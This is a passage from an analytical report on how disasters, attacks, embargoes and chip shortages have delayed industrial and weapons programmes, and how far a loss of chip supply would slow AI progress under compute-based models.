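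Mergers may be one reason hard-drive prices stayed high after the flooding. In the spring of 2011, months before the floods, Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's hard-drive business and Seagate agreed to buy Samsung's. That left three manufacturers in an industry that once had scores, which reduced the pressure to cut prices. Tom's Hardware's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices* notes that drive makers earned strong profits during the shortage.

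Hard drive makers were also losing customers to flash memory, which tablets and many new laptops used, so they had less reason to invest in cheaper disks. Larger drives also no longer reliably cost less per gigabyte. Backblaze found in 2017 that 6-terabyte drives still cost more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte ones after at least three years on sale. The floods may have caused some of the move to flash, because expensive hard drives made flash better value by comparison. That part of the move would count towards the delay, but flash was getting cheaper anyway.

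A flood should make prices jump and then fall at their old speed, while mergers and falling demand should slow the decline for years. Backblaze's figures show both the jump and the long slowdown. The floods clearly caused the jump and about a year of lost shipments. Their contribution to the second year is less clear, because two companies absorbing acquisitions had less reason to cut prices quickly. Two years is better read as an upper estimate of the effect of the floods alone.

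Backblaze also tracked how well it adapted. If prices had followed their pre-flood trend, it would have spent $1.78 million on drives over the two years. Buying the same drives as before would have cost $2.92 million, but it spent $2.31 million. It switched brands, took drives out of cheaper external models, and asked friends and customers to buy drives for it. This saved a little over half of the extra cost, but these measures didn't increase the world's supply of drives. Backblaze got drives that other people would have bought, much as a rich AI developer might in a chip shortage.

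### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

The chip shortage that began in late 2020 came mostly from a surge in demand. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted a record 1.15 trillion chips shipped in 2021, and sales rose by 26%. People working at home wanted more electronics, and when carmakers that had cancelled orders early in the pandemic tried to reorder, chipmakers had already promised the capacity to others. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce vehicle production in 2021 by 7.7 million. By spring 2022 the average wait for an ordered chip was about 27 weeks, roughly double the usual time, according to the financial firm Susquehanna.

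A fire in March 2021 made things worse by stopping production at a Japanese factory owned by Renesas, a big supplier of chips for cars. Renesas took just over three months to restore its capacity, a useful figure for how long recovery takes when a single factory is damaged and the whole industry can help.

The shortage ended in a glut. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* reports that memory stocks reached 31 weeks' worth in early 2023 and that conditions were normal again by 2024. Carmakers mostly lacked older, cheaper chips, so the episode provides little evidence about how AI development would cope without accelerators. But it does show that buyers can suffer badly even while total output is rising, if production is committed to products other than the ones they need. The memory shortage of 2026 is similar, except that demand from AI is now crowding out other buyers. PC Gamer's *Some reports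 suggest that DRAM prices have plateaued or even fallen* reports that memory prices rose fourfold in under six months. None of the accidents in this section raised prices that much.

### How the recoveries compare

| Event | Supply lost | Time to recover | Prices | Longer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resin explosion, 1993 | 46% of Japanese resin output | Plant restarted in under five months | Memory roughly doubled on the spot market | Shortage until the end of 1995, mostly from other causes |
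| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | About six days of TSMC's output | 90% of output by the eighth day | Memory passed $20 a chip, then fell to $10 in weeks | No clear effect |
| Thai floods, 2011 | Factories behind a quarter to nearly half of hard drives | About 11 months for shipments | Nearly doubled for one common drive, and took two years to return | Much slower price falls, mostly from other causes |
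| Shortage of 2020 to 2023 | No fall in total chip output in 2021 | Two to three years, depending on the chip | Higher for many chips | Memory glut by early 2023 |
| Taiwan earthquake, 2024 | Under 1% of a quarter's memory output | Three days at TSMC | Almost flat | No measurable effect |
| Kumamoto earthquake, 2026 | Part of one plant's output | Restart began within about a day | Little effect expected | Too early to tell |

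Early forecasters overestimated how long Sumitomo and the Taiwanese fabs would be out of action, but underestimated how long the hard-drive crisis would last. Pundits predicted three months to a year, and Backblaze says nobody guessed two years.

Price rises are also a poor guide to how much production an accident stopped. In 1993 prices doubled while chipmakers still had weeks of resin in their warehouses. In September 2013 a fire at an SK hynix plant in China that made over 10% of the world's memory wafers raised spot prices by about 20% before anyone knew how bad the damage was (Evertiq (2013)). In 2024 a strong earthquake hardly moved prices. The state of the market beforehand explains much of the difference.

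### Would recovery from an attack look the same?

In all these cases most of the world's chip industry kept working, so a damaged plant could get machines, spare parts and engineers from companies that had no emergency of their own. None of the accidents removed most leading-edge production at once, as a war over Taiwan might. Every plant owner would then need the same few toolmakers at the same time, and ASML already expects to fall short of demand. A loss ten times as large as Renesas's could therefore take much longer than three months to repair, even if each plant had the same damage as Renesas's.

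Stocks might also be smaller than in past cases. In 1993, resin buyers had two or three months to find another source, and in 2024, memory buyers could draw on ample supplies. But AI companies have recently been short of chips even without a disaster, so fewer unsold accelerators would be available to fill the gap.

An attacker, unlike an earthquake, could wait for a plant to be rebuilt and then strike again. A chipmaker in Taiwan knows roughly how often earthquakes happen and can build for them and insure against them, as TSMC had done in 2024. Standard commercial property insurance, however, excludes acts of war. Dow wouldn't reopen an existing plant because it feared competition once its rival recovered. Investors in a new fab would have a stronger reason to hesitate if the area had just been attacked, unless a government took on the risk.

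Governments might well do so, and they would probably also decide who got the remaining chips. Even after the 1993 explosion, the Japanese government began monitoring how companies used the resin. Industry sources told Dataquest to expect Japanese users to be supplied first, then American ones, then Korean ones. A government that considered AI vital to its security could give its own AI developers priority, leaving phone makers and foreign developers to bear most of the shortage.

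## What did attacks and embargoes do to other programmes?

In four cases, unlike in accidents, an attacker wanted the shortage to last. The Allies bombed German ball-bearing factories in 1943, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2009, and the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. For each, we can compare the delay people expected with the delay that followed, and ask how anyone could know what would have happened otherwise.

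### German ball bearings

In 1943, plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, which most machines with rotating parts need. The Combined Chiefs of Staff's *Plan for Combined Bomber Offensive from the United Kingdom* (1943) estimated that bombing could eliminate 76% of German bearing production. The planners predicted "immediate and critical repercussions" for tanks, aircraft and artillery, but didn't say how many months of production Germany would lose. The Otago Daily Times' *Works Inactive* (1943) reported that, after a second big raid in October, an American general said the works were idle and the Germans might eventually restore them to 25% of capacity.

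The raids did a lot of damage. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a large official study based on German records and interviews, found that Schweinfurt's output in September 1943 was 35% of its level before the first raid in August. But by the autumn of 1944, about a year later, bearing production was back to its old level despite further attacks. The Survey found "no evidence" that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

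Germany had large stocks of bearings, and the bombs damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them. The government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. American losses in October were so heavy that the bombers stayed away for four months, which gave the Germans time to spread out the industry. By February 1944 the main manufacturer had moved 549 machines elsewhere, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history. The combined American and British attack that month was the heaviest yet on the town, but it hurt bearing production less than the October raid had.

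The economist Mancur Olson thought the planners had misunderstood how an economy responds to a shortage. Mark Harrison describes his argument in a column for VoxEU. The planners' models assumed that each product needs a fixed amount of each input, so the scarcest input determines output:

weapons = min(bearings ÷ b, steel ÷ s, labour ÷ l)

where b, s and l are the amounts that one weapon needs. If bearings are the scarcest input, losing 76% of them means losing 76% of the weapons.

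Olson pointed out that German factories used many ball bearings in places where simpler plain bearings would do. When supplies fell, they switched to plain bearings there and saved the ball bearings for machines that really needed them. So whether something is a necessity depends on what people use it for. If e is the share of normal supply that goes to essential uses and r is the share of supply that remains, essential production falls only when

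r < e

Suppose essential uses took 40% of Germany's bearings. Losing 76% of the supply would leave 24%, and essential production would fall by two-fifths. Losing a third would leave 67%, more than enough for essential uses.

The real loss was much closer to a third than to 76%, because a 65% fall in a town that made half of Germany's bearings cut national output by about 33%. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later said the first raid cut production by 38%, which is close to that figure if he meant the whole country. He thought the October raid destroyed 67% of Schweinfurt's capacity. Even if the town made two-thirds of Germany's bearings, as some estimates suggest, that would be a national loss of about 45%. The raids therefore don't show what would have happened if the plan had fully succeeded.

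Speer thought the Allies had come close. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010) reports that stocks covered only six to eight weeks, and that factories sent men with knapsacks to collect each day's bearings. Speer believed that concentrated bombing of arms production could largely have decided the war in 1943. He also said that not one tank or plane went unbuilt for lack of bearings. Both claims could be true, because a near miss wouldn't show up in the output figures. But a near miss also made Speer's management look better. Harrison and Voth warn in *War of attrition* (2025) that German sources with a clear reason to tell the truth are hard to find.

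The 1944 campaign against synthetic oil supports Speer's point about persistence. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and underground plants. But synthetic oil plants were too big and complex to disperse easily, and the bombers returned each time a plant restarted. The largest plant averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack until the end of the war.

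The oil campaign also showed the limits of substitution. The same plants made much of Germany's nitrogen, which is used in both explosives and fertiliser. Agriculture had been getting 54% of the supply. When monthly output fell from 75,000 tons to 20,000, the government eventually stopped supplying farms. But 20,000 tons was only 27% of the old total, less than the 46% that had gone to other uses, so r had fallen below e. The Germans resorted to mixing rock salt into the explosives in their shells. Olson accepted that substitution had such limits, and thought it works best in a rich economy that loses only part of its supply.

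Harrison and Voth explain that a British team estimated the effect of bombing on German output by comparing 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that the bombers had mostly left alone. A before-and-after comparison would have suggested that bombing helped, because German arms production roughly tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944. From April 1943 to June 1944 output rose in both groups, but the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the others. Their war production fell only 6% short, because the Germans pushed most of the loss onto civilian industry. The comparison between towns misses any damage that spread through the whole economy, since that would have lowered output in the unbombed towns too.

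The British team also estimated how much every arms plant could have produced in each quarter, and compared the total with Germany's actual output. Production first fell short of its potential in the spring of 1943 and started to fall in the third quarter of 1944. Harrison and Voth roughly estimate that between these two phases the weight of bombs rose 3.5-fold, while the loss of war production rose nearly eightfold. Civilians had absorbed most of the earlier losses and had little left to give up.

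Adapting also took a lot of resources. Germany relocated 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, which used more than 70% of the available construction materials. German sources estimated that Messerschmitt fighter production lost up to half of its potential output to dispersal between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. So the raids on bearings may have done damage by forcing Germany to adapt, even though nobody could find an effect on the number of weapons.

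### Iraq's Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The Israeli government said Iraq intended to use the reactor to make atomic bombs. It said Israel couldn't wait because the reactor would start up in July or September, and bombing it after that would spread radioactivity over Baghdad. The government's statement included no estimate of how long the strike would delay an Iraqi bomb.

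Iraq never replaced the reactor. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists to show that the strike had set off a secret weapons programme. Before the strike, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without an organised effort to build one. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on enriching uranium. Enrichment was slower and harder than using plutonium from a reactor, but within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

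Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. He is not a reliable source, because some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons turned out to be wrong, but Braut-Hegghammer's research also shows that the programme grew a great deal.

It is also unclear how much of a threat the reactor was. International inspectors were due to monitor it, and French technicians worked on the site, so Iraq would have had trouble secretly diverting material. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the ruins in 1982, thought the design was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. If he was right, Israel destroyed a slow route to a bomb, which Iraq then replaced with a more serious one.

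Defenders of the strike reply that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway. The historians Hal Brands and David Palkki studied captured Iraqi records and found that he had been talking since the late 1970s about how nuclear weapons would help in a war against Israel. The strike destroyed an expensive reactor, and if Saddam would eventually have ordered a weapons programme anyway, it probably delayed him by several years. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war and inspections that followed ended the programme.

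The two sides mostly disagree about what Saddam would have done if the reactor had survived. Nobody can observe that, so historians rely on records of what Iraqi leaders wanted and when they made decisions. These records suggest that Saddam wanted a bomb before the strike but set up an organised programme only after it. The strike could therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years, made no difference to the timing, or brought it closer.

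### Stuxnet and Iranian enrichment

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created it, and that American officials thought the operation had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Neither government has officially acknowledged creating the worm.

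Outside experts have mostly estimated a smaller effect. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear programmes, used inspection reports to estimate that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. It concluded that this slowed the plant's expansion but didn't stop Iran from building up its stock of low-enriched uranium. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attack, and that Iran may even have benefited because it learned where its defences were weak.

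Part of the difficulty is that Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that Iran normally replaced up to 10% of them each year. If the 1,000 centrifuges failed over six months, ordinary breakdowns could account for about 450 of them.

Barzashka's evidence is also incomplete, because Iran's capacity might have grown faster without the attack. The operation may also have caused delays that inspectors couldn't measure, for example by making Iranian engineers distrust their equipment. Even so, a two-year delay seems high for the loss of about a ninth of the machines, and that estimate of the delay came from officials in the government behind the operation. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by the time it signed a nuclear agreement in 2015.

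### American chip controls on China

China is the closest test of what happens when AI developers can't get enough chips. In September 2022, a few weeks before the American export controls on chips, the US national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips, but he didn't say how many years that should be.

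American controls on chip sales to China have changed so often that it's hard to treat them as one event. Nvidia responded to the first rules with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, which it could sell to China until October 2023. It then designed a weaker chip, the H20. The American government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20.

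In May 2025, about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data on large AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, though the data covered only a fraction of the world total. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

If compute triples every year, as in the earlier worked example, a fivefold gap is a lag of

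log 5 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.5 years

Chinese models were therefore less than half as far behind as Chinese hardware. This suggests that a lag in hardware doesn't cause an equal lag in models, but there are several reasons to be careful about that conclusion.

Chinese developers probably have more compute than the official trade figures suggest. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it.

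Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries, which a count of the chips inside China would leave out. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on Nvidia chips in a data centre there.

Stockpiles also delay the effect. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips before the rules tightened. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew wide attention at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could legally sell these chips to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success showed little about how a company would manage without good chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem and that the ban on advanced chips was.

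Chinese developers can also learn from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use as training material. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it stands to benefit if the accusation is believed. But copying of this kind would help explain why China is less far behind in models than in compute.

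The biggest problem is that we don't know how far behind Chinese models would have been without the controls. Huawei's PanGu-α, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, came out in April 2021, nearly a year after GPT-3 and well before the controls began. If China would have stayed seven months behind anyway, the controls had no effect on the average gap. If it would have caught up, they account for all seven months, and if it would have taken the lead, they account for more.

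A comparison with Europe is inconclusive. The French company Mistral could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford, yet its models were mostly behind the best Chinese ones in 2025, so access to chips is not enough by itself. But China has more AI researchers and much larger technology companies than France, and might have done far better than Mistral with the same access.

China has been making more of its own AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. On paper, each has about 80% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so 600,000 would equal about 480,000 H100s. That is about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

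Some of this production also depended on foreign suppliers. TSMC made many of the processors in Huawei's earlier AI chips after an intermediary ordered them, and Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory from Samsung. Production could slow when these stocks run out. The quality of the chips is another problem. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips and had to go back to Nvidia.

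### Which lessons apply to chips?

Olson's argument about bearings applies to AI only while leading developers can outbid less important users for much of the world's compute, and their room to do so is shrinking. AI also has no equivalent of the plain bearing, a cheap and plentiful part that does nearly the same job as a ball bearing.

Germany needed only to get bearing production back to its old level, whereas the AI industry would also have to make up the growth it had missed. German manufacturers moved their machines into small workshops, which a fab's owner can't do. But keeping German oil production down took open war and control of the air. A single act of sabotage would be more like the raids of 1943, after which Germany had months to recover.

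Stuxnet is a useful guide to the effect of small losses. Losing a ninth of the installed stock of AI chips, in a world where that stock triples every year, would cause a lag of

log(9 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.05, and 0.05 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.11 years

or less than six weeks. Nobody could find a delay that short in the record of AI progress. Iran's enrichment was also a single government programme under heavy sanctions, whereas chipmakers can usually buy replacement equipment on the open market.

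The Iraqi case is mainly a warning about how governments react. Saddam put far more into his nuclear programme after the strike, and a government that lost its chip supply to sabotage might do the same with AI. But a determined dictator can start an enrichment programme with a few thousand people, while making advanced chips takes thousands of suppliers in many countries. Even with more money, a government could rebuild its chip supply only as fast as those suppliers could expand.

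China's experience does concern chips, but it shows how restrictions affect a country that is following a leader. Chinese developers could smuggle chips because other countries were still making them, rent computers abroad, and learn from American models that kept improving. None of these would help much in a worldwide shortage of new chips. The seven-month gap is therefore a poor guide to how long such a shortage would delay AI, and the delay could well be longer.

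## How much does AI progress slow when chip supply falls?

China's seven-month gap shows how a follower copes with too few chips, but to estimate how a worldwide shortage would affect the leaders, we need a model that connects chips to AI progress. The clearest so far is the one Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025. The opening section gave its main formula, but some steps in the derivation hold for gradual changes in chip supply but not sudden ones.

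### From compute to time horizons

The model starts from

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so

growth of Y = ε × (growth of A + growth of C)

where ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute.

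Algorithms improve through research, which the model describes with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is compute for experiments, λ reflects the return on it, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

If algorithms fall behind the growth in experiments, the top of this fraction outgrows the bottom and A speeds up. If algorithms get ahead, A slows down. Growth settles where the top and bottom grow equally fast, which means

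growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Finally, suppose developers always split their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, so that C and E both grow as fast as the total. Combining the equations then gives the opening section's formula, in which the time horizon grows in proportion to total research compute if ε is constant.

### How well does the evidence support it?

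To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so compute is almost the only thing that varies. They gave each family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted a single slope to 30 data points. The slope explained about 91% of the variation that the starting levels didn't (an R² of 0.906). Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

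The estimated ε was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But most of the time horizons in this test were estimates from other benchmarks. The trend flattened at the top, so a curve fitted better than a straight line. A slowdown forecast to delay AI that can do one-week tasks by two years under the straight line would delay it by seven years under the curve.

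The test also checks only the link from compute to time horizons, not the research equation.

In the main forecasts, which are based on OpenAI's spending projections, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than it otherwise would. These delays result from a slowdown that never ends, so they would be a reasonable guide to sabotage that permanently lowered the growth of chip production, but not to an interruption followed by recovery.

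### What if compute stops growing?

Suppose sabotage stops the supply of new accelerators completely, while the old ones keep working. Compute for training and experiments stays flat. The formula for smooth growth then gives zero, as if AI stopped improving at once. But researchers could still run experiments on the chips they had, and the research equation shows how far that would get them. With E constant, its solution is

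A^β = A₀^β × (1 + β × g × t)

where A₀ is the level of algorithms when compute stops growing, g is their growth rate at that moment, and t is the number of years since. A^β therefore rises in a straight line. Algorithms keep getting better, but more and more slowly.

This example uses β = 1, which roughly fits OpenAI's record if doubling the experiments doubles the pace of discovery. It assumes that algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year (g ≈ 1.25) and the time horizon had been doubling every seven months.

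| Years without compute growth | Improvement in algorithms | Growth in time horizon | Growth in time horizon in the baseline | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 11-fold | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 35-fold | 2.4 |

After two years, algorithms have improved as much as they used to in one, and AI is about a year and a half behind.

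The formula is inaccurate here because algorithmic progress takes time to reach its new growth rate. With λ = 1, the adjustment is half complete once experimental compute has doubled, which takes six months if compute grows fourfold a year and a year if it grows twofold. If compute stops growing, the adjustment never finishes.

The model also assumes that developers turn new chips into better AI immediately. They actually need months to train and release an AI system, so a shortage or a recovery would affect released systems only after a delay.

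The lag after the shortage depends on how production recovers, as in the earlier stock-and-flow example. If compute returns to its baseline, algorithms catch up quickly. When experimental compute grows fourfold a year, about three-quarters of the total to date was used in the latest year, so an earlier gap soon stops mattering. If compute resumes growing from where it stopped, the lag in the example slowly rises from one and a half years to two, because the progress researchers made during the shortage becomes a shrinking part of the total.

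### Could better algorithms make up for lost chips?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Researchers usually measure it as the improvement in AI that growth in compute doesn't explain, so any error in their compute figures affects the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, fell by a factor of three each year. In 2026 Anson Ho estimated a factor of ten for all stages together. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest. The 3.5 in the example comes from Whitfill and colleagues, whose 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

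Even a tenfold improvement in algorithms each year doesn't by itself make up for lost chips, because algorithms would also have improved without the sabotage. They make up for the loss only if the shortage makes developers find improvements faster, and in this model it slows them down. The next table repeats the two-year example for each estimate, with β = 1 and compute growing about 3.9-fold a year in the baseline.

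| Source | What it covers | Improvement per year | Lag after two years without compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages | 3.5-fold | 1.5 years |
| Ho | All stages | 10-fold | 1.5 years |

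Faster progress in algorithms barely changes the lag, because it speeds up both histories. The lag depends more on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For a 3.5-fold improvement, the lag is 1.5 years when β = 1, about 1.4 when β = 0.5, and about 1.7 when β = 2.

The lag could be longer if the best algorithms only work well with a lot of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

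capability = min(A, C) × C

If training compute stops growing, better algorithms soon stop helping, because developers don't have the compute to take advantage of them. But developers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because those were the runs they expected to do. In a long shortage they would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do, though nobody knows how much they would find.

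The recent speed-up in AI progress may also be a problem for the compute model. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizons started growing 40% faster in October 2024, and that growth in its own index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every seven months in the example. The inference that ε is constant relies on steady growth, so faster progress without a matching rise in compute growth would undermine it.

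Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same on OpenAI's measure of pretraining. Most of the progress in between must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning. A new method can therefore speed up progress a lot without a similar jump in pretraining. But reasoning models also use a lot of compute to answer questions, so this doesn't show that the same progress was possible with fewer chips.

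### Does research need more chips or more researchers?

The compute model's most important assumption is that more research labour, whether human or AI, doesn't make algorithms improve faster. If it does, a developer short of chips could hire more researchers or use AI systems to do research instead.

Whether that would help depends on how well labour can replace compute. Suppose research output is

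2 ÷ (1/E + 1/L)

where L is labour, and both inputs start at 1. Output is then also 1. If compute falls by half, no amount of labour can bring output back to 1, because even infinitely many researchers would only just restore it. Economists call such inputs complements. If output were instead the average of E and L, which makes them perfect substitutes, a 50% increase in labour would fully make up for the lost compute.

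Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two were substitutes in their basic model, but complements when they allowed for the growing size of the best AI models. If researchers have to test ideas on AI models close to the largest size, each test needs more compute as those models grow. In a chip shortage, the largest models might stop growing, and the compute needed per test might stop growing too. The shortage would then do less damage than the second result suggests.

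In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. With researchers included, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, if compute stopped growing but hiring continued at the same pace, the time horizon would eventually grow at about a tenth of its old rate.

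AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can multiply much faster than staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than people until June 2026, but by mid-August were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each human workday. An hour of an agent's work isn't worth an hour of a researcher's, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Still, research labour at OpenAI no longer fits a model in which it grows 1.6-fold a year.

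Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company says its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

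It is much less clear how much this speeds up research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have therefore more than doubled what each researcher gets done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He says others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 for a similar measure in the spring. Anthropic said in its August risk report that research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

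Even a large speed-up in labour wouldn't show how much AI progress slows when chip supply falls, because removing one limit exposes another. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI says compute also limits its progress and may matter more as other limits fall away. Its researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but they had both more compute and better agents, so it's unclear which was responsible.

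AI agents also run on accelerators, so a developer that replaced experiments with AI labour during a chip shortage would still need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A shortage today would therefore reduce both experiments and AI labour, whereas a shortage in 2020 would have left nearly all the labour unaffected.

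### What if AI speeds up its own research?

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the research feedback loop would have to be for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They multiply three things:

strength of the loop = return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

If the result is above 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one, and progress speeds up by itself. If it is below 1, progress slows unless chips, staff or other inputs keep growing.

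They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. Research inputs and algorithms had each been growing about threefold a year, so they take the return to research to be about 1. Each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms is worth about 6.5 points on the index. The loop therefore reaches a strength of 1 if each additional point raises research effort by

1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%

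To see how close we are, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. AI had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it gave engineers little clear benefit. That comes to

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

and a loop strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. With Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 instead, the gain is under 3% per point and the strength is about 0.2.

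Both figures are averages, though, and AI probably helps more with each point now than it did in early 2025. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the latest nine points, the loop would already have reached the threshold. Two of the paper's co-authors say in a note on it, METR (2026), that this link is the most uncertain one in the model and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One of them, Parker Whitfill, also developed the compute model that assumes there is no such loop.

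Some evidence suggests that the loop will weaken. In an experiment by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but had mostly run out of ideas after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human effort kept producing improvements for longer. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that can only pick the low-hanging apples. But the experiment covered only one task, and better agents might find improvements that these agents missed.

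AI doesn't have to replace researchers completely to cause a large acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI can take over from human researchers, but it leaves out the possibility that too little compute for experiments would hold research back, so we can't use it to predict what would happen in a chip shortage.

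A feedback loop with a strength of 0.6 would still need more chips, so stopping production would slow AI roughly as the compute model predicts. With a strength above 1, AI could keep accelerating on the chips already installed, so losing new ones would delay it much less. The loop was too weak to matter before about 2025, so the compute model is more reliable for sabotage in those years than in the late 2020s.

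### How much can a developer gain by moving chips around?

Developers also have chips that aren't doing research. If OpenAI had moved all the chips that served users to research in 2024, its research compute would have grown by about 36%, judging by the spending figures in the opening section. In a world where compute triples every year, that is worth

log 1.36 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.28 years

or a little over three months. A developer can only do this once.

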